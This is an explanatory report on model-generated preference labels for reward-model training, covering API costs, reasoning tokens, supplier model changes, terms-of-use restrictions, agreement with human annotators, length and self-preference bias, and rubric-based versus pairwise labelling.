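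### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper labels

The last column of the table adds an assumed 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each call, which makes a Sonnet 5.5 label more than five times as expensive. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for it. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists these "thinking" tokens at the output rate. OpenAI charges the same per token at every reasoning level, so a higher level costs more only because the model writes more.

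Reasoning tokens can cancel the fall in prices. A label from Sonnet 5.5 costs as much as one from GPT-4 did in 2023 if the model uses about 2,600 reasoning tokens per call. A label from GPT-6 Astra reaches that cost with about 340. The saving also comes from moving to newer models. OpenAI still sold the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its original price in September 2026, so repeating the old procedure with that model would save nothing.

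The other choices in the procedure multiply the bill too. For a single model,

cost per label = orders × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / share of labels kept

Longer responses cost more to compare because they add input tokens. With the same instructions and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 would compare two research reports of 5,000 tokens each, in both orders, for about six cents. That is more than twice the cost of a summary pair with the same amount of reasoning, but expert comparisons like those that Lv and colleagues collected can cost several dollars each. The saving per label is therefore largest on long material, provided the model judges it well enough.

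### One model or several

Some buyers may prefer to have several models vote on each label. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time. If they all make the same errors, for example because they all prefer longer answers, the majority is still right only 84% of the time, and the label costs three times as much as one from a single model.

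Asking one model repeatedly can reduce its agreement with human labels. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled 16 explanations for each order of a pair, instead of one, and averaged the verdicts. Agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop at the highest level of randomness. They suggest that the random sampling produced worse explanations.

Panels of models from different suppliers have become affordable because the suppliers charge similar prices. Puter's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol the same rates as Sonnet 5.5, so labelling a pair with both models would cost about a cent if their explanations are short. Among cheaper models, the price-tracking site CostBench lists GPT-6 Luna at the same rates as Haiku 5.5. A panel still needs to see each pair in both orders, because its models may share a bias towards the first response.

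### Speed

Lee and colleagues expect model labelling to be faster as well as cheaper, but give no times. Microsoft offers batch results within 24 hours, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*. The small team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* would take seven to eleven months to label 92,000 pairs. A buyer could send as many pairs as that team labels in a week in one batch and get the labels back the next day.

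This comparison is rough because twenty-four hours is the supplier's limit for a job, not a measured labelling rate, and Anthropic restricts how quickly customers can send requests according to their usage tier. Speed matters most when a training run has to wait for labels, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, and batches are too slow for that. Anthropic sells a faster mode for some models, which produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, but for Opus 5.5 it costs four times the batch price.

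### When the supplier changes the model

A dataset of model-generated labels can be impossible to reproduce if the supplier changes or withdraws the model. Lee and colleagues warn that this could affect their own work, because Google may alter the PaLM 2 models it offers.

A dated model name such as "gpt-4-0613" refers to one version, which gives buyers some protection against changes in the model. A name ending in "latest" may refer to different versions over time. OpenAI says it will point two such names, both for cybersecurity models, to newer models as they appear and adjust the price to match. If a supplier does this halfway through a labelling project, two different models will have labelled the dataset, and the buyer may not know which pairs each one labelled.

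Fixed versions are also temporary. OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models on their own data. Existing fine-tuned models, including any custom labellers that buyers trained there, will work only until OpenAI retires their base models.

OpenAI's contract gives customers limited protection against model changes. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI reserves the right to update its services and promises to notify customers when an update "materially reduces" what the services can do. A new version that chooses shorter responses slightly more often could change thousands of labels without meeting that description. Price changes take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them.

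A buyer can at least detect changes in labels between model versions by keeping the prompts, settings, version names and raw answers, then relabelling a fixed sample with the new version. If 10% of the labels changed in a sample of 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and the check would cost around $2 with Sonnet 5.5. The buyer should also relabel the sample once with the old version while it is still on sale, because some labels may change even when the model has not.

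### Restrictions on training with the labels

Suppliers let customers own the output but restrict its use. OpenAI forbids business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them.

A reward model that stays inside the company might qualify for the exception, since it sorts responses by quality. But the exception does not mention reward models, and it is less clear whether it covers using the reward model's scores to train a chatbot. If that counts as using the output to develop the chatbot, a company that sells a competing chatbot would be in breach. The breach could be expensive, because the agreement's usual ban on claims for indirect damages, such as lost profits, would not apply.

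ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a similar clause from Anthropic's commercial terms, which bars customers from using the service "to train competing AI models" without approval. According to the site's summary, Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 also forbids customers to train any other AI model on outputs without prior authorization. If so, the policy is broader than the commercial terms and would cover even an in-house reward model. Google likewise forbids customers to use its Gemini API to develop competing models.

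OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid users to present output as human-generated, so a crowdworker who submits ChatGPT's choice as their own violates those terms. The buyer may then unknowingly train a model on output whose use OpenAI restricts.

Suppliers can also cut customers off. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it provided to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than a week's notice, and in August it ended OpenAI's access to Claude. A labelling project that depends on one supplier faces the same risk, though neither case involved preference labels.

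### Running an open-weight model

The alternative is a model with downloadable weights. The buyer can keep the same version throughout the project, read the token probabilities and label confidential text without sending it to a supplier. No one can withdraw the model or raise its price, although its licence may also set conditions on training with its output.

It is not necessarily cheaper. The buyer pays for hardware by the hour, so the cost per label depends on how many pairs the machine gets through:

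cost per label = hourly cost of the machine / pairs labelled per hour

If a suitable machine costs $20 an hour, it would have to label about 4,400 pairs an hour, each in both orders, to match the price of Sonnet 5.5 with short explanations. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, Sonnet's price is higher, so about 800 pairs an hour would be enough, but the machine would also take longer on each pair. Matching the price of Haiku 5.5 with short explanations would require about 88,000 pairs an hour. Idle time and setup would raise the machine's cost per pair.

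A smaller open-weight model would label pairs faster, but the PaLM 2 results are a reason to check its position bias first. If the model chose the same position in 56% of pairs and the buyer dropped those, it would have to label about 2.3 pairs for each one kept.

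## Do model-generated labels match human ones and train equally good models?

On some tasks, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but on others they agree with people much less often. In the most direct comparison of training results, which used models from 2023, people liked models trained on model-generated labels about as much as models trained on human labels.

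A buyer can test model-generated labels by comparing them with human labels, checking whether another run or another model gives the same labels, or training a model on them and measuring how good it is. The same labels can do well on one of these tests but not on the others.

### Agreement with human labels

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 72.1% of pairs judged for harmlessness and 69.1% of pairs judged for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. However, they tested PaLM 2 only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are probably easier than the rest. Smaller versions of PaLM 2 matched human labels on fewer of the summary pairs, 73.8% for the small model and 62.7% for the extra-small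 one.

A low agreement figure can also mislead if the sample contains unusually hard pairs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained in-house experts agreed with annotators hired from the public about 70% of the time, but with GPT-4 only 64% of the time. The first figure comes from 209 pairs that both groups labelled as better, worse or equal. They gave opposite answers on only 4.5% of these, so most of their disagreements involved a tie. The GPT-4 figure comes from 85 pairs, which the team picked mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. Those pairs are probably harder than average, so GPT-4 might well agree with the experts more often on a random sample.

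On the 85 pairs, GPT-4 matched the outside annotators only 44% of the time, so it was closer to the experts. But the published figures do not fit the description of the sample as one chosen for disagreement. The experts differed from both GPT-4 and the outside annotators on 9% of pairs. Combined with GPT-4's rates of agreement with each group, this implies that the experts sided with the outside annotators against GPT-4 on 27% of pairs and that all three agreed on at least 35%. The experts and outside annotators would then have agreed on at least 62% of pairs.

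### When can a model replace an annotator?

The agreement rate a model could reach depends on how much people disagree with each other, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the model is good enough. Two statistical tests address this by comparing the model with a human annotator on the same items.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that compares a model with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least three people to label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. Each person is left out in turn, and the model and that person are compared on how many of the remaining people they match on each item. Whichever matches more wins the item, and if they tie, both win.

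With three annotators and two options, the result depends only on pairs where the model disagrees with the left-out person and the other two people agree with each other. Suppose this happens on 22 of 100 pairs, and the other two side with the model on 12 and with the person on 10. The model leads by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers allow the model a head start, ε, because its labels are cheaper, and calculate

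t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the person's lead over the model (here −0.02), s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences (0.47) and n is the number of items. With no head start, t is −0.4 and the model fails. With a head start of 0.1, t is −2.5 and the model beats this annotator. To pass overall, it has to beat at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once. The size of the head start can therefore decide the outcome.

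Calderon and colleagues tested models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed their test with some prompt. The test assumes that the annotators' collective judgement approximates the right answer and that the same people label every item. Having the same people label everything is often impractical for preference data, where many people may label a few pairs each.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that condition. They need at least three human labels per item, but any annotators can supply them. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a panel of human labels for each, replaces one label per panel with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws. By default, for the panel size on which the researchers calibrated it,

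margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

This margin is fairly generous. Suppose it applies to panels of three, and labels split evenly between left and right. If people agree on 72.6% of pairs, as in the study by Ouyang and colleagues, a model can pass by matching them on just over 68.5%, given enough pairs. If people agree on only 63%, it can pass with just over 57%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each model used the best of five prompting techniques. That figure may be too high if the same items were used to choose the prompt and run the test. A buyer can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on separate pairs. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so the researchers recommend running the test for each new task.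 About 100 items are often enough.

Both tests use annotators' shared judgement as the standard, so a model can pass by sharing their mistakes, such as trusting copied summaries, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators apparently tended to do. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when differences between groups matter, and advise against using it when alpha among human annotators is below 0.2.

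### How many human labels can a model save?

A model that is not good enough to replace people can still reduce the number of human labels a buyer needs. Suppose the buyer wants to know how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The model labels a large set of pairs, people label a random sample of them, and the buyer calculates

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + w × (model's rate on all pairs − model's rate on the sample)

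The buyer uses the sample to measure how the model's choices differ from people's, and the weight w determines how much the model's labels count. With the best weight and a very large set of model labels, the buyer needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels to reach the same precision as with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and people's.

If labels split evenly between the two sides, the correlation ρ between model and human labels is twice their agreement rate minus one. A model that agrees with people on 78% of pairs has a correlation of 0.56 and saves about 31% of the human labels. Saving half would require about 85% agreement, which is hard to reach when human labels are noisy. If each human label is right 84% of the time, even a model that is always right agrees with only 84% of them and saves 46%.

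The correction adjusts an average, such as a chatbot's win rate, but not the labels on individual pairs that a reward model learns from.

### Stability across repeats and models

Repeating an identical prompt is a weak check on a model, since at the lowest randomness setting the model should give nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong. Swapping the order of the two responses is more informative because it exposes position bias.

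Another check is to compare labels from different models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with passages that did or did not contain the answer. Four other models then labelled the 2,400 responses, recording whether each one attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule converted one model's labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

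When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the independent labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. The other 7% presumably became ties. Most of this stability comes from 957 pairs in which the preference depended on whether a response answered or refused, which is easy to judge. Of those pairs, 99.8% kept the same preferred response. By subtraction, only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) did. In those 263 pairs, the models had to compare the quality of two answers, which is closer to ordinary preference labelling.

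Models that agree may also share an error. All four models judged correctness against the same expert-written reference answer, so a mistake in it could have caused the same error in all their judgments. Models can make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text or from each other's output. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models does not replace checks by legal experts.

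### Random noise and systematic bias

Random errors in labels do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a judge flips each label by chance with probability e. If a share p of error-free labels would favour response A, the share in the noisy data is

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If labels are flipped at random at a rate e below one half, the response that would be preferred more often without errors is still preferred more often with them. A reward model can therefore still learn which response is better, but it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about twice as many at an error rate of 16%.

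Repeat labels also reduce random noise. If a judge has a 62% chance of choosing the better response each time, the majority of three independent labels is right 68% of the time, and more labels do better still.

Suppose the worse response is longer and the judge is biased towards length. The better response leads by 0.5 on quality, but length adds 1 to the worse response's score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge picks the better response only 38% of the time. A majority of three labels is right 32% of the time, and with enough repeats the majority is almost always wrong. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes the majority label more consistent but doesn't remove the bias.

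More training data does not help either. If longer responses win too often throughout the dataset, the reward model learns to reward length.

### Length

People are influenced by length too. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, summaries from the models trained on preference labels averaged 161 to 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. People preferred the trained models' summaries to the starting model's 71% to 73% of the time. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that this would fall to between 59% and 61% if the summaries were equally long. So more than half of the trained models' lead over 50% was associated with length. Some of that part of the lead may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

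A judge could therefore match human labels well and still have a length bias. A buyer can find out whether a model's bias is stronger than people's by running the same regression on both sets of labels for the same pairs.

The direction of the bias varies between judges. Franzone and colleagues tested several on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of response pairs based on supplied documents. When conciseness was the criterion, the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B chose the more concise answer to a question only 37% of the time. SFR-Judge-8B, a model built for judging, chose it 98% of the time but chose the more complete of two summaries only 32% of the time.

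Length can also distort training even when every label is right. In the legal dataset, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and full answers around 100, so a model could learn to judge responses by length instead of by whether the passages supported the answer. Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. The model's accuracy at recognizing the better response rose only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After they rewrote responses to make the lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%. Part of the gain may have come from testing on pairs that included similar rewritten responses.

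### A model's preference for its own outputs

A model that labels preferences may favour responses that it or a related model wrote, which can distort a label when the two responses come from different models. A buyer can measure this bias by comparing the model's choices with people's on the same pairs. If people prefer the model's responses 55% of the time and the model picks them 70% of the time, the bias is 15 percentage points.

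How much harm this does depends on whether the judge's own responses are better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, though for another purpose. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter one, as if it had labelled every pair and always chosen itself. This raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

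Always choosing its own responses did not harm the model because they were better on average. If the other responses came from a stronger model, the same bias would produce labels more like the reversed set. The differences are small, though, and could partly reflect variation between training runs.

Using a judge unrelated to the models being judged reduces the risk that it favours its own responses. The judges in the legal study came from different model families than the models that wrote the responses. When both responses come from the same model, a judge also can't favour its own over another model's. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same version of PaLM 2 as the starting model and as the source of the reward. People preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

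### Weak checks of correctness

A judge may also reward a fluent answer without checking whether it is true. In some ContextualJudgeBench examples, the documents do not contain the answer, so the better response is a refusal. SFR-Judge-8B chose the refusal 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Selene-1-Mini-8B, another model built for judging, chose it 32% of the time and Skywork-Reward-8B only 2%. Training on such labels would teach a model to answer when it should refuse.

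These judges have only eight billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do much better. The four larger judges in the legal study agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had refused. They agreed less on whether the passages supported an answer (84.3% agreement, kappa 0.379) than on whether it was correct (94.2%, kappa 0.771). Having a reference answer may have made correctness easier to judge, but the judges also had four labels to choose from for support and only two for correctness.

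### Do the labels train equally good models?

Lee and colleagues trained separate models on human labels and on PaLM 2's labels, then had people evaluate the results. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the last two columns of the table show how often people preferred the trained model to the starting model. For harmless dialogue, they show the share of responses people rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

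| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, PaLM 2 labels | Final result, human labels | Final result, PaLM 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the model trained on PaLM 2's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The first model scored higher on harmlessness, but that score doesn't account for helpfulness, so a model that refused every request could get 100%.

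Reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better on all three tasks, but did not lead to better final models. The test labels came from the same datasets as the human training labels, so part of the advantage may come from learning those annotators' habits. In another comparison, a prompt that made PaLM 2's labels agree more with human ones led to a better final model, even though the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). A buyer who compares labels only by reward model accuracy could therefore choose the wrong set.

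Adding pairs labelled by PaLM 2 to the human-labelled data did not improve the summaries. People preferred summaries from the model trained on both to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

### Training pairs without a judge

For some kinds of training, a judge may be unnecessary. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3, an open recipe in which GPT-4o scores responses from several strong models at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts but generated each pair of responses with two small Qwen models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.0 with the original data and to 63.4 with the cheaper pairs.

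This comparison changes both the responses and the labels. To isolate the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the small models' pairs. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, so paying for a judge brought no gain overall. GPT-4o's labels scored higher than the size rule's on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but lower on the mathematics benchmark MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

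The experiment had no human-labelled version, and the benchmarks mainly test skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The size rule also cannot rank two responses from the same model or record what a particular group of users wants. The rule may therefore be a good substitute for labels of general ability, but not for labels of taste.

Geng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model, in which a student learns to prefer a stronger teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's. The student can improve if

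(a_c − a_r)(1 − a_0²) − a_0 × overlap > 0

Here a_c, a_r and a_0 measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. The overlap is positive when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker one does. Teachers' errors rarely overlap with the student's in this way if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's and there are many ways to be wrong. The student can then become better than both teachers, even though many labels are wrong.

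Training a model to prefer better responses to worse ones does not always improve it. The same 8-billion-parameter model got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that the method taught it to avoid good responses, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

Training can also exaggerate a trivial difference between responses. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. Before training, the model wrote about six headings per response. Afterwards it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading.

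## Do criteria fixed in advance make labels more consistent or more accurate?

In two direct comparisons, annotators agreed more often when they answered narrow questions written in advance than when they chose the better response overall. There is less evidence that such criteria make labels more accurate. In the most direct test, lawyers identified the intended order of quality more accurately when they chose between two documents than when they scored them with expert rubrics, although document length may explain much of the difference.

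### Four forms of criteria

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest under the roof. Response A gives clear steps: wait until dusk, climb a ladder and soak the nest in petrol. Response B says only to keep the windows shut and call a pest controller. To choose between them, an annotator has to weigh A's useful detail against the danger of its advice. Predetermined criteria split this decision into smaller ones.

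| Form | What the annotator decides | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions | Which response is more helpful, and which is safer? | More helpful | Safer |
| Capabilities scored from 0 to 5 | Practical planning, awareness of risk, clear writing | 4, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | Does it explain how to remove the nest? Does it avoid dangerous advice? Is it on topic? | Yes, no, yes | No, yes, yes |
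| Rubric for this prompt | Says to wait until dusk (+2), recommends a professional (+2), recommends petrol or fire (−5) | −3 | 2 |

An annotator who scores helpfulness and safety separately no longer has to weigh one against the other, but still has to decide what each word means. A list of capabilities is more specific and stays the same for every item. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list, which includes spatial reasoning and knowledge of science, to choose training examples for models that process images and text. The method scores individual examples, not preference pairs, but an annotator could score two responses in the same way.

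An annotator who scores from 0 to 5 has to keep the difference between a 3 and a 4 steady across hundreds of items. A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions, each with only one threshold to keep steady. A rubric written for a single prompt narrows the task further, because the annotator mostly looks for particular statements, but someone has to write a new rubric for every prompt.

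Turning several scores into a preference label requires weights:

total score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

With equal weights, the capability scores add up to 9 for A and 10 for B, so B wins. If planning counts double, A wins by 13 to 12. The person who sets the weights decides how to trade off detail against danger once for the whole dataset. This stops annotators from each making that trade-off in their own way, but a bad choice of weights affects every label. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, gives its three ratings fixed weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

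### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness with a single overall preference. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a fuller answer. The refusal is more harmless and the other more helpful, so an annotator who can give only one label has to favor one quality over the other.

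Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. If each label is a choice between two responses and annotators choose each side equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Assuming for simplicity that every pair is equally hard and has one right answer, the rates imply that a single label is right 81%, 79% and 74% of the time, respectively.

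Both gaps would be larger than the margin of error if each figure came from 1,000 independent pairs, but with only 200, chance could explain either gap.

Researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. These approval rates are closer to a measure of accuracy, but only by the researchers' own standard. If the researchers could see the original labels, they may also have approved some in close cases where they would have chosen differently.

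Two narrower labels are not more consistent when taken together. If agreement on helpfulness were unrelated to agreement on safety, two annotators would give the same answers to both questions on only 46% of pairs. The benefit depends on how the developer uses the labels. A developer who always puts safety first could rely on the safety label, which has 66.5% agreement, and use helpfulness only to break ties.

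Dai and colleagues instead trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. For the harm model, annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, after checking it against 14 categories of harm. This adds information that a comparison can't provide: whether both responses are acceptable or both are dangerous. The loss for the harm score C adds two terms to the usual one:

−log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w × C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l × C(y_l) )

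Here y_w is the more harmful response, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The added terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, making zero the boundary between them.

The researchers then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The penalty for harm grew when the score exceeded the limit and shrank when it didn't. They also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, but the adjustable penalty did better in GPT-4's evaluations.

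A chatbot trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. Some of the difference may come from the training method rather than the labels, because this chatbot had no separate limit on harm.

### Why 89% agreement and a kappa below 0.1 are not comparable

In *VisionReward* (2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 89.29% of yes-or-no answers about generated images and 89.33% of those about generated videos. By contrast, in *SoliReward* (2025), Lian, Zhong and colleagues cite a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 from one trial of *VideoScore* (2024), an earlier project that used a rating scale with several levels. They attribute the low figure to unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores.

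These figures don't establish a large advantage for yes-or-no questions, because 89.3% is raw agreement, not kappa. If annotators answered "yes" half the time, 89.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. If they answered "yes" 94% of the time, it would give a kappa of 0.05. The true kappa could be anywhere between these values, or lower. The answers to some of Xu and colleagues' questions were probably mostly "yes" or mostly "no", because few of the images and videos were very good or very bad.

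Yes-or-no answers can also hide disagreement. Xu and colleagues had annotators choose from graded options, then converted each choice into several yes-or-no answers, such as whether an image was at least "good". If two annotators always chose neighbouring levels on a five-level scale, they would never give the same rating, but they would agree on three of the four yes-or-no answers, or 75%. Fleiss' kappa, by contrast, may understate agreement on a scale, because it usually treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 5.

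The projects also trained their annotators differently. Xu and colleagues worked with a specialist company, selected annotators after training and gave them more than ten examples for each judgement. Careful training might have produced good agreement on a rating scale too.

### Pass-or-fail labels against pairwise choice

Lian and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the same five people label a set of generated videos in two ways: marking each video as a pass or a fail, and comparing videos in pairs. The labelers agreed on 77.33% of pass-or-fail labels (Fleiss' kappa 0.49) and 54.67% of comparisons (Fleiss' kappa 0.35).

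The smaller gap in kappa suggests that the formats had different numbers of options. If the researchers calculated raw agreement in the same way for both, chance agreement was about 55% for pass-or-fail and 30% for comparisons. Three options can't give a chance rate below 33%, so annotators must have had at least four possible answers when they compared videos. Some of the disagreement may have been about ties or degrees of preference rather than which video was better.

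Which format is more consistent also depends on the videos, because comparisons are hard when two videos are close in quality and pass-or-fail labels are hard when a video is close to the threshold. Suppose an annotator passes a video of quality r with probability σ(r) and prefers one video to another with probability σ of the difference in their qualities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Videos with qualities of 2 and 2.2 would pass 88% and 90% of the time, but annotators would choose the better one only 55% of the time. If the qualities were 1 and −1, annotators would judge each video correctly 73% of the time and choose the better one 88% of the time.

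The two good videos both pass, so their consistent labels produce no preference. At the pass rate implied by the published kappa, only about 45% of random pairs would contain one pass and one fail. Lian and colleagues work around this by pairing a passing video with a failing video from a different prompt. This produces many more pairs, but if videos usually pass on easy prompts, a reward model might learn to favour those prompts.

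The pairs that remain should rarely be backwards. If 77.33% agreement means each label is right 87% of the time, and passes and fails are equally common, both labels are wrong in only about 2% of mixed pairs. In another 23%, one label is wrong, and both videos should have passed or both should have failed. These estimates hold only if errors are random. A shared misunderstanding of what counts as a pass would make the true error rates higher.

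### Rating scales with checklists and training

Rating scales can produce good agreement too. For *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 15 annotators rate videos from 1 to 5 on visual quality, how well the video matched the prompt, and physical consistency, with a short checklist for each dimension. Annotators studied examples, completed pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos and received feedback from reviewers. In two trials of 30 videos each, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92.

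The researchers changed several things after *VideoScore*, so this doesn't show that the checklists caused the improvement. They reduced the number of dimensions from five to three and deliberately included videos from both early, weak models and recent, strong ones. A wider range of quality makes ratings easier to reproduce and raises alpha, even if annotators are no better at telling similar videos apart.

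He and colleagues also report that all annotators' scores were within one point of each other for 80% to 97% of videos. On a five-point scale, annotators can still disagree a lot within that margin. When Claude 4 Sonnet scored 4,951 videos from sampled frames and the annotators' comments, its score was within one point of the human score 84% of the time but matched it exactly only 32% of the time. A one-point difference could easily reverse the preference between two similar responses.

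The scores in *WorldReasonBench* reached an alpha of 0.744, but the researchers calculated it after sending disputed videos to more annotators, so it is a weaker measure of how consistent the first ratings were.

### Do more criteria help?

Lyu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether a longer list of criteria is worth having. They used GPT-4o to label about 15% of a pool of 2.6 million training examples, then trained smaller models to label the rest. The labels recorded how much each example required each capability, and the example's style, such as a caption or a multiple-choice question. They then trained other models on examples chosen with these labels and compared them with a model trained on the full pool.

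| How the examples were chosen | 5% of the pool | 10% of the pool | 30% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.3% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Single quality score | 90.1% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Capability scores only | 89.2% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| Style labels only | 92.1% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Capability scores and style labels | 93.2% | 94.8% | 99.1% |

The percentages show average benchmark performance relative to the model trained on all the data. On average, style labels alone improved on random selection and capability scores alone did not, although Lyu and colleagues write that both did. Capability scores were no better than random selection at the smallest budget and worse at the other two. They helped only when combined with style labels, perhaps because the highest-scoring examples were otherwise too similar.

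The choice of annotator model also mattered. At 30% of the pool, direct labels from Qwen2-VL gave 97.9%, while those from LLaVA-OneVision gave 94.7%, less than random selection. A detailed list of criteria does not make up for a weak annotator. However, this experiment was about selecting training examples, and a scheme that fails at that might still work for comparing two responses to the same prompt.

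### Lawyers with and without rubrics

None of these comparisons had a known order of quality to test the labels against. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed one in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 responses at each of three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) for each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The prompt for each level described the analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance that the response should have.

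The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer worked through the tasks in random order, alternating between two methods. For one task, they scored a response from each level with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For the next, they compared responses from the three levels in pairs and chose the better one in each of the three pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

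| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher-quality response | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the higher-quality response won, with a tied rubric score counting as half a win. Guessing would give 0.5. The gap of 0.127 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.067 to 0.186, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

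The gap is much larger in the rank correlation because the lawyers' judgements on each task are pooled before the levels are ranked. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 67% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 therefore reflects the pooled judgements of a large group, and a buyer who pays for one label per pair should expect accuracy closer to 67%.

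Pooling scores from more lawyers would give a better estimate of the score each level gets under the rubric, but it can't correct a rubric that gives the levels nearly the same score or puts them in the wrong order.

All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges also had a higher win rate with pairwise choices than with rubrics. With rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave better responses more points but also deducted more from them for faults. Removing these deductions substantially improved its ranking but made little difference to the lawyers' results.

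### How much of the advantage is length?

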